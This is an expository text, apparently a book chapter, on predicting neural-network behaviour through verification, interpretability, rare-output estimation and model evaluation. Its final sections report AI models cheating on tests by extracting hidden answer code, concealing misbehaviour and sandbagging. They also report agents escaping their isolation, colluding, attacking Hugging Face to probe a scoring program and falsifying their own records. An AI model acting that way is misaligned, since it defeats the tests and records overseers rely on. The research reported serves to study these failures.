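Even a correct forecast of the index leaves a lot of uncertainty about the score on a single benchmark. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, staying low while the questions are too hard for the models and levelling off when few remain unsolved. Suppose the odds of solving a question double with every 3 points on the index. At 15 points a year, the score on a benchmark would rise from 5 to 95 per cent in about 20 months. A forecaster who misjudged the benchmark's difficulty by 6 points, or about five months of progress, could predict a score of 50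 per cent when the actual score would be 20 or 80.

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute compared experts' expectations with recent benchmark results and concluded that the median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially. If experts had only misjudged the difficulty of individual benchmarks, they would have overestimated progress on some and underestimated it on others. The consistent underestimate suggests that they also expected general progress to be slower than it was.

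## Analysing a network after training

Once training has fixed a network's weights, anyone who has them can run the network to find its output for one input. It is much harder to establish how the network behaves on all inputs, or on inputs so rare that a sample would miss them. Researchers have tried to do this by using software to prove properties of networks, working out which algorithm the weights carry out, and estimating probabilities from the weights.

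### Proving a property of a whole region

To verify a network, an engineer specifies a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. A program called a verifier then tries either to prove that every input in the region gives an acceptable output or to find one that doesn't. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) does this for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks, each of which takes five numbers describing the situation and chooses among five pieces of advice. The paper proves, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

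Each hidden neuron in these networks applies a nonlinear function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns the weighted sum z into max(0, z). If z is positive, the neuron is active and passes z on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Fixing which neurons are active makes the rest of the problem linear, so standard methods can quickly determine whether any input breaks the condition. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which gives up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

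Katz and colleagues built a verifier that avoids checking every combination of active and inactive neurons. It searches for values that would break the condition being checked, and at first lets some neurons' outputs not match their inputs. It then repairs the mismatches one at a time, and tries the active and inactive cases separately only for neurons that the repairs fail to settle. Many neurons never needed this separate treatment, and the method handled networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could.

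A verifier that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist, because the problem is NP-complete. A violating input is easy to check once someone has found it, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Katz and colleagues showed this with a member of that family called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle has variables that can be 0 or 1 and a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. For three values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expression

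1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. One ReLU can therefore represent a clause, with 1 − r standing for "not r". The outputs for n clauses add up to n only if every clause is true, so anyone who could quickly tell whether a network's output can reach n could quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

The region of inputs also includes values between 0 and 1, which are not valid in the puzzle. Another ReLU can exclude them, since x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The expression printed in *Reluplex* also accepts 0.5, but the result holds with this repair. NP-completeness is a weaker obstacle than Rice's theorem, because a verifier that splits every neuron will always get an answer, though it may take far too long.

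### An example with two neurons

Most current verifiers first calculate bounds on the output and split neurons only if the bounds are too loose. Suppose that a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 0.6.

The simplest way is to carry ranges forward through the network. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so y is at most 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. This bound is too loose to prove the property, because h₁ reaches 1 only when x is 1, and then h₂ is 0.5 rather than 0.

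A verifier can keep track of this connection by bounding each neuron with a straight line in x. Over this range, h₁ is never above (x + 1)/2, the line that joins its values at the two ends. Similarly, h₂ is never below s(x − 0.5) for any slope s between 0 and 1. Together these give

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2s(x − 0.5)

When s is 0.25, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.75 for every x. No other slope gives a smaller bound, so straight lines alone can't prove the property either.

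The verifier now splits the second neuron into two cases. If x is at most 0.5, h₂ is 0 and y equals h₁, which is at most 0.5. If x is at least 0.5, both neurons are active and y = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x, which is also at most 0.5. This completes the proof with one split. In a larger network, the verifier would calculate new bounds after each split and split again only in the cases it had not yet proved.

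### What verifiers can handle

The best tools in the latest annual competition used this combination of bounds and branching on graphics processors, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days.

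The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The properties included the following:

| Network | What the verifier has to prove |
| --- | --- |
| Image classifier | No change to the pixels within a set limit alters the label |
| Estimator of how many records a database query will return | A larger input never gives a smaller estimate |
| Predictor of settings for a power grid | The settings do not break physical limits by more than a set tolerance |
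| Safety certificate for a controller | The safety conditions hold in every state within set bounds |
| Sentence classifier | Every point in a box of number lists gets the same label |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to what verifiers can prove, because the difficulty also depends on the size of the input region. Some problems for the 138-million-parameter image classifier allowed only one pixel to change. The competition also included small vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models. Their developers cut them down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters to make verification feasible.

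Accuracy and ease of proof can also conflict. In one set of problems, a network trained to be easy to verify labelled 83.5 per cent of small test photographs correctly. For 66 per cent of the photographs, a verifier could also prove that changing each pixel by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 would not make the label wrong. About 7 per cent of the proof attempts ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. A wider network, also trained to be easy to verify, labelled 85.4 per cent correctly, but the proofs covered only 60 per cent of the photographs and 14 per cent of the attempts ran out of time.

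Verifiers can be wrong. In the competition's main track, the organisers counted 955 incorrect or unsupported answers from one unfinished tool, 94 from the tool that came fourth, and one from the winner. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a running network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require every tool to produce a proof that another program can check, like the one the seL4 developers produced for their kernel.

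### Why "this text is harmless" has no formula

The formula for the sentence classifier in the table captures little of the property of language it is meant to express. The developers used a separate network to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. They then changed characters, words or the whole phrasing without changing the meaning, and found the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained all the variants. The verifier has to prove that a classifier with 128 hidden neurons gives every point in the box the same label. A paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside the box. The proof also does not cover the much larger network that turns sentences into numbers.

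Proving that a language model's answers are harmless would be harder still. With an image classifier, the condition to prove is that one score is higher than the others. But whether a text is harmful depends on what it means, who reads it and what they do with it. The same facts about a poison may help one reader treat a patient and another commit murder, and nobody knows how to write this distinction as inequalities between the model's output numbers.

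An engineer could instead define harm using another model's output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) suggests defining "writes buggy code" by asking GPT-4 whether the code contains any bugs. This definition is precise, but a proof based on it would show only that GPT-4 finds no bugs. Any mistakes GPT-4 makes would become part of the specification, and the verifier would have to analyse both models.

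### A network that learned modular addition

A programmer who understands an algorithm can predict its results without proving anything about each line of code. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to get this kind of understanding from a trained network's weights. In one of the most complete examples, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means that counting past 112 returns to 0. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13.

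The network was trained on only some of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but still failed on most of the others, so it had memorised the answers. After much more training by the same procedure, its accuracy on the sums left out of training rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

In the weights, Nanda and colleagues found an algorithm based on trigonometry. The network represents each number as an angle, using cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the number a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It combines the two inputs with the standard identity

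cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. For each possible answer c, it then works out cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the remaining angle is then a whole number of turns.

If k is 1, each position takes up 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees. The numbers 55 and 71 become angles of 175.2 and 226.2 degrees, which add up to 401.4. Subtracting a full turn leaves 41.4 degrees, the angle for 13.

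The network uses several values of k, which helps it distinguish the right answer from wrong ones. When k is 1, the answers 12 and 14 score cos(3.19°) ≈ 0.998, almost as high as the right answer, 13. When k is 40, an error of one position becomes 127 degrees and scores about −0.61. Other wrong answers then score close to 1, but which ones do so depends on k. Only the right answer scores high for every k, so it has the highest total when the network adds the scores.

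### Gradual changes behind a sudden jump

Nanda and colleagues could then look for the algorithm in earlier stages of training. They calculated what they called the restricted loss by removing every frequency (value of k) that the finished algorithm doesn't use from the network's calculation. This measures how well the network would do with the trigonometric algorithm alone. For the excluded loss, they removed only the few frequencies that the algorithm does use, to measure how much the network can still do by memorising.

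Both measures changed steadily before accuracy on unseen sums jumped. As *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) summarises it, the network first memorised the training sums, then gradually built the general algorithm, and finally removed the memorised answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023), the jump came in the final stage because the memorised answers had until then interfered with the general algorithm. Scoring can't be the whole explanation here, since the loss on unseen sums, which is a continuous measure, also fell abruptly.

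Someone watching these measures during training would have known the jump was coming, but Nanda and colleagues had to analyse the finished network before they knew which frequencies to measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers usually apply such measures retrospectively.

The survey also describes a theory of grokking that did predict something new. Varma and colleagues (2023) proposed that memorisation and the general algorithm compete during training. Weight decay, which is part of the training procedure, keeps shrinking the weights and so favours whichever solution works with smaller ones. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, whereas the general algorithm needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are. The theory therefore predicts that the general algorithm will replace memorisation only when there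 are enough examples.

If this theory is right, a network that has grokked should go back to memorising when researchers continue training it on far fewer examples. A network trained on an amount of data near the crossover should learn to generalise only partly. Varma and colleagues observed both effects. Researchers can use the theory to predict how a network will respond to a change in its training data, though so far the evidence comes mainly from small networks and artificial tasks.

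### Other algorithms for the same task

Zhong and colleagues (2023), whose results *Clustering and Alignment* describes, later found that networks trained on modular addition don't all use the same algorithm. They identified two, the Clock and the Pizza, which both place the numbers on circles. The Clock adds the two numbers' angles, while the Pizza takes the midpoint between their positions on the circle. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the sum of the angles, so its direction gives the answer. If the two numbers are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to determine. Circles with other frequencies can then supply the answer.

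For ordinary addition of multi-digit numbers, Quirke and Barez (2024) found yet another arrangement, in which transformers handle the digits in parallel and use different algorithms for different positions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the various solutions to modular addition are versions of one more abstract algorithm. Even if they are, their differences matter for predicting mistakes, because the Clock has no special difficulty with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Researchers who understand one trained network still have to check whether the next one works the same way.

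### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation may describe the main part of what a network does but omit something that occasionally changes the answer. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested explanations by using them to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of K numbers.

Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but the number of runs grows quickly with the length of the input. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 17 million inputs of length 4 and about 10¹⁸ of length 10. A shorter proof can use an explanation of how the network works, for instance that it gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. There are only 4,096 ordered pairs of numbers, so a program can check for each pair whether the larger one gets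 enough extra weight. Separate checks can show that copying a number raises the right output score.

The shorter proof gives a weaker result because it doesn't check every combination and must allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. The proven accuracy may therefore be far below the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the network gave tighter bounds for the same amount of calculation. Researchers can therefore grade an explanation by the tightness of its bound, which is a stricter test than whether it sounds convincing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also recommends grading explanations by tightness.

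The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent pattern added up. Suppose an explanation ignores 1,000 terms, each of which could be +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, the sum will typically be about 0.3 in size. A proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for a sum as large as 10, which could easily be more than the difference between the right answer's score and the next one. Gross and colleagues suggest giving up the worst-case guarantee and estimating what usually happens instead. They also warn that they studied only very simple networks, and that the part of their proofs that deals with what the network copies remained long.

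### Estimating rare outputs

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, have been looking for estimates of this kind. They are particularly interested in failures too rare to show up in tests.

Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs in transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose eight simple ways of generating random inputs, such as strings of English words. For each one, they picked 256 tokens that the model produced with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. The methods could use only 65,536 runs. They all drew samples, but they also used information from inside the network.

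One approach, importance sampling, generates inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output, then corrects for the change. If this makes an input 1,000 times as common, each occurrence counts a thousandth as much. Wu and Hilton used the network's slopes (how much each input token raises the target's score) to decide which tokens to make more common.

Their other approach estimated the probability without finding an example. Just before a transformer produces its output scores, its state is a list of several hundred numbers. Wu and Hilton split each list into two parts that were uncorrelated across the sample and assumed that the parts were independent, so they could combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial cases from 65,536 runs, and a shortcut lets a computer count the ones that produce the target without listing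 every case.

Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by this method of recombining parts, and both did better than ordinary sampling. But importance sampling requires finding inputs that cause the rare output, which can be impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen result. The probability of that result is still easy to estimate by treating the function's results as random.

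These experiments covered single-token outputs, on inputs whose tokens were chosen independently. The dangerous outputs developers worry about involve long texts or sequences of actions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem with a method that also relies on samples but approaches the rare event in stages. If a tenth of inputs reach a certain score, a tenth of those reach a higher one, and so on for nine stages, the final event has a probability of one in a billion, although no single stage is rare.

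### Estimates without samples

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that estimates a network's average output without running the network on any inputs. The idea is easiest to see with a single ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), where the input z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Calculus gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating it by sampling with a typical error of 0.001 would take about 340,000 random values of z.

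For a whole network, the method approximates the distribution of neuron values layer by layer, using summary numbers called cumulants. The first cumulants are the neurons' averages, the second are their variances and covariances, and higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The change in the cumulants is straightforward to calculate when a layer forms weighted sums. The ReLUs are harder, so the method replaces max(0, z) with a series of polynomials and keeps only the most important terms. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

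Wu and colleagues proved that, for a similar type of network and a small enough target error, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the method beat sampling over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer.

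These networks were untrained and had random weights. Random weights make the calculation easier because a sum of many unrelated terms is close to a normal distribution, which a few cumulants can describe. Training creates relationships between neurons that a few cumulants may miss. The method also gets less efficient as networks get deeper. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out the Alignment Research Center's plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train it until the estimate is acceptably low. This would require the method to work on trained networks, as well as a mathematical definition of catastrophe.

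### Predictions about large models

Researchers can't yet describe a large language model's whole algorithm, but they can find patterns of activity inside it and test what happens when they change them. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a pattern they had linked to morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern in an ordinary model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them, as expected if the pattern causes emergent misalignment.

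Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic made a more specific prediction in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, they found activity associated with the words "rabbit" and "habit", which suggested that the model chooses a rhyme first and writes the line to fit. The line usually ended in "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the activity for that word, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added activity for "green", the line ended in "green".

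These experiments are good evidence about causes because the researchers predicted the effect of a change before making it. But predicting the effect of a particular change to a model is easier than predicting how the model will behave in an unfamiliar situation. Lindsey and colleagues also reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

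The Alignment Research Center takes a stricter view of what it means to understand a network. In *AlgZoo*, its researchers ask whether they can calculate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as they could estimate it by sampling. They trained tiny networks to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest had 10 parameters and handled lists of two. The researchers worked through this network's linear regions by hand and calculated that it should fail on about one in 13,000 lists, very close to the measured rate.

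The researchers had an almost complete understanding of a network with 32 parameters, which handled lists of three numbers. The next one they studied closely had 432 parameters and handled lists of ten with 95.3 per cent accuracy. They worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do; one, for instance, tracks the largest number seen before the most recent one. Most of the other 11 had too many connections for this kind of analysis, and the researchers couldn't use what they knew to estimate the network's accuracy well. They have published the network as a challenge, and say that matching sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection would be a major breakthrough. None of those networks has more than 1,408 parameters.

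## How testing stands in for analysis in neural networks

The language models people use are far too large to analyse completely, so developers learn how these models behave mainly by testing them. An evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and scores the results. The score depends on the model, the tasks, the scoring rule and the harness, which is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory. In two evaluations of OpenAI models in 2026, changing only the harness or the scoring rule greatly changed the result.

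### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then carry out a plan. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people who have solved the same games, so a player who solves every game but takes too many actions does not get full marks.

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, used it to test GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next and shortens conversations that grow too long. The scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons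 before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's weights were the same throughout. With effort set to "none", it scored 34 points higher in the second harness than at maximum effort in the first. The effort setting made a large difference in the Standard harness, where "low" was worse than "none", but little in the other.

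ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the memory features its own developer built for it. Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9 per cent circulated widely beside the 7.8 per cent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra, which is still a very large increase.

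The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, so ARC Prize does not claim that a near-perfect score makes Astra generally intelligent.

### What a failed test leaves open

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score had puzzled OpenAI, since the model had solved hard problems in mathematics and finished other video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages, so the model lost its record of earlier moves.

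When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the same scale. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with these changes. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize later found an effect in the same direction in its own run of Astra.

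The first result did not measure what the model could do. When a conventional program gives a wrong answer on a correct test, the tester has found a fault. But when a language model fails at a task, it may lack the ability, or the prompt or harness may have failed to elicit it. Snell and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity with fine-tuning.

A single successful run shows that a model has an ability, provided that it solved the task legitimately. Failed runs, however many there are, are weaker evidence that it lacks one, because a better harness that nobody has tried might let it succeed. A developer who claims that a model is too weak to do something dangerous therefore needs a further argument, such as that the testers tried at least as hard to draw out the ability as any later user will.

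### An estimate that depends on how cheating counts

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for their developers and the public, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a test of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50 per cent time horizon.

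GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in tests by METR (2026), which detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
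| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that take people eight hours each. It solves three honestly, fails at three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 per cent and its estimated horizon is below eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is above eight hours. If the tester leaves those runs out, the rate is 50 per cent and the horizon is exactly eight hours. The treatment of cheating matters most on the longest tasks, because there are few of them and they largely determine the estimate. When METR left out the runs with cheating, it had no data for several of these tasks.

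A run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly, and none of the three rules supplies that information. Counting the run as a failure probably understates the model's ability, and counting it as a success may greatly overstate it. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test results supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond others of the time. OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.

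### Forecasting rare behaviour from a sample

Even when everyone agrees on how to score a test, n independent runs without a failure only put the failure rate below about 3/n. A developer may test a thousand prompts and then release a model that answers billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast failures at that larger scale from a smaller test in which none occurred.

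Testers can learn more from each prompt than whether it succeeded once. A chatbot's answers vary, so a request it refuses once may succeed on the thousandth attempt. Each prompt has some probability p of drawing out the behaviour, which Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability. A tester can estimate p by repeating the prompt many times. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, the tester can calculate p in a single pass from the probabilities the model assigns to that sentence's tokens.

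Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest p, and a larger set of prompts will usually contain some with an even higher p. Jones and colleagues predict how much higher using extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in large samples tend to follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the Gumbel distribution applies here.

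The method first converts each p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let S be the share of prompts that score above ψ. If the Gumbel assumption holds, then for high scores

ln S = c − kψ

for some constants c and k, so the points lie on a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n prompts, the worst should be at about the level that a share 1/n of prompts exceed. Putting S = 1/n gives ψ = (ln n + c)/k, and undoing the conversion gives

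−ln p = C/n^(1/k)

where C is another constant. The quantity −ln p for the worst prompt therefore falls as a power of the number of prompts.

Suppose the worst 1 per cent of prompts have a p of at least 1 in 10,000, and the worst 0.1 per cent have a p of at least 1 in 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9 between the two levels, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by 0.75. Extending the line gives a −ln p of 5.2 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 3.9 for the worst of 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore succeed about 2 per cent of the time, although no prompt in the test succeeded more than about 0.1 per cent of the time.

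A model can also be dangerous when no single prompt is likely to make it fail. If users send 100,000 prompts and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^100,000, or about 86 per cent.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, but 72 per cent were within a factor of ten. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. It also guessed too low 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the Gumbel method. Guessing too low is more dangerous than guessing too high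 because it may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The method did better at predicting how common bad prompts would be. A prompt counted as bad here if the probability of a revealing keyword passed a set level. The forecasts covered levels that few or none of the test prompts had reached, and they were off by a factor of six or seven, compared with thousands for the simpler method.

Most of these tests used the probability of one sentence or keyword, which takes little computation. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the forecasts were right in 75 per cent of cases about whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest p were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 when no prompt in the test had passed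 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it. The line also rests on only ten points, so a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for the worst prompt on sets up to 900 times the size of the smallest test. A forecast for billions of prompts would extend the line much further, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far. The tester also has to know which behaviour to look for.

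*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) develops the same idea with a more efficient way to estimate each prompt's risk. It tests the forecasts by dividing 7,725 prompts into a test set and a simulated deployment. All the prompts are versions of 309 original queries, so the experiment gives little information about new kinds of requests.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

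Models can also sometimes detect differences between test prompts and real ones. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". This matters for prediction if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. It might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it treats the harm as imaginary. It might also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call "sandbagging".

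In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. Their measure is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

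These scores also depend on the test design. In one experiment, Li and colleagues found that every model they used as a judge rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Questions chosen because they worked well with one model could leave another scoring close to chance. The scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and it may not do so unprompted.

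A tester also can't rely on a model's answers to show whether it has detected a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the internal activity that phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator" produced in six open models, and used the difference to classify other prompts. At the best layer of each model, this separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7 on the same scale as before. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that the prompt might be a test. The internal signal for a prompt was also almost useless for predicting whether the answer would mention a test.

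Experiments that change a model's awareness have had mixed results:

- A talk published as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more.
- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues, who added or removed thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning. This changed how often the model acted covertly.
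- The same review cites Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that the effects of changing awareness varied in size and direction between models, and Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects in open reasoning models when they added or removed such thoughts.

These results can all be correct. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Nayan et al., 2026) reports that the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently. A model's written thoughts may also have little influence on an answer it would have given anyway. Suppressing internal features is more direct, but it may also change other things about the model.

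Where a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, test inputs no longer represent real use. Testers of conventional software can often repair an unrepresentative sample by adding the missing inputs, but more tests don't help here if the model recognises them as tests. Suppose that a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and never misbehaves in those, but otherwise misbehaves with probability p. Only about 30 of 300 clean runs then provide any evidence about p. The upper bound on p is about 10 per cent, although the usual formula applied to all 300 runs would give 1 per cent.

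The tester seldom knows what share of the tests the model recognises, and can't work it out from the test scores. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves that such scores alone cannot reveal a gap between behaviour in tests and in use, because a model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only in tests can produce identical scores. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested.

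Developers can try to make tests harder to recognise. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that open models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, and that removing certain instructions about the model's own thinking eliminated it. Developers can also change the model's internal activity during the test. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They could confirm that this worked because they had trained the difference into the model and knew what to expect, but someone testing an ordinary model can't check the result this way.

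### The attack on Hugging Face

In its June 2026 post, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the misconduct was so open, because a developer that noticed it would probably also notice worse. It said it might worry more if a later model showed much less misconduct, because that model could have learned to evade detection.

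Less than two weeks later, OpenAI began a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on different models, including an unreleased one. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

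The earlier tests had correctly indicated that the model would cheat, but they did not measure what hundreds of agents would do together. METR found that the agents jointly achieved things none could have achieved alone, and that some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. This is emergent behaviour in Mogul's sense, and no number of single-agent tests would have revealed it. The 700 agents that joined the attack also can't be counted as 700 separate observations of how likely an agent is to join, because their runs were not independent.

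The evaluation had other conditions that its designers had not intended. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. Failing such a task gives no information about ability. The agents also wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had reached their answers, and some tried to alter the record of what they had done. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, so the test record was not fully reliable.

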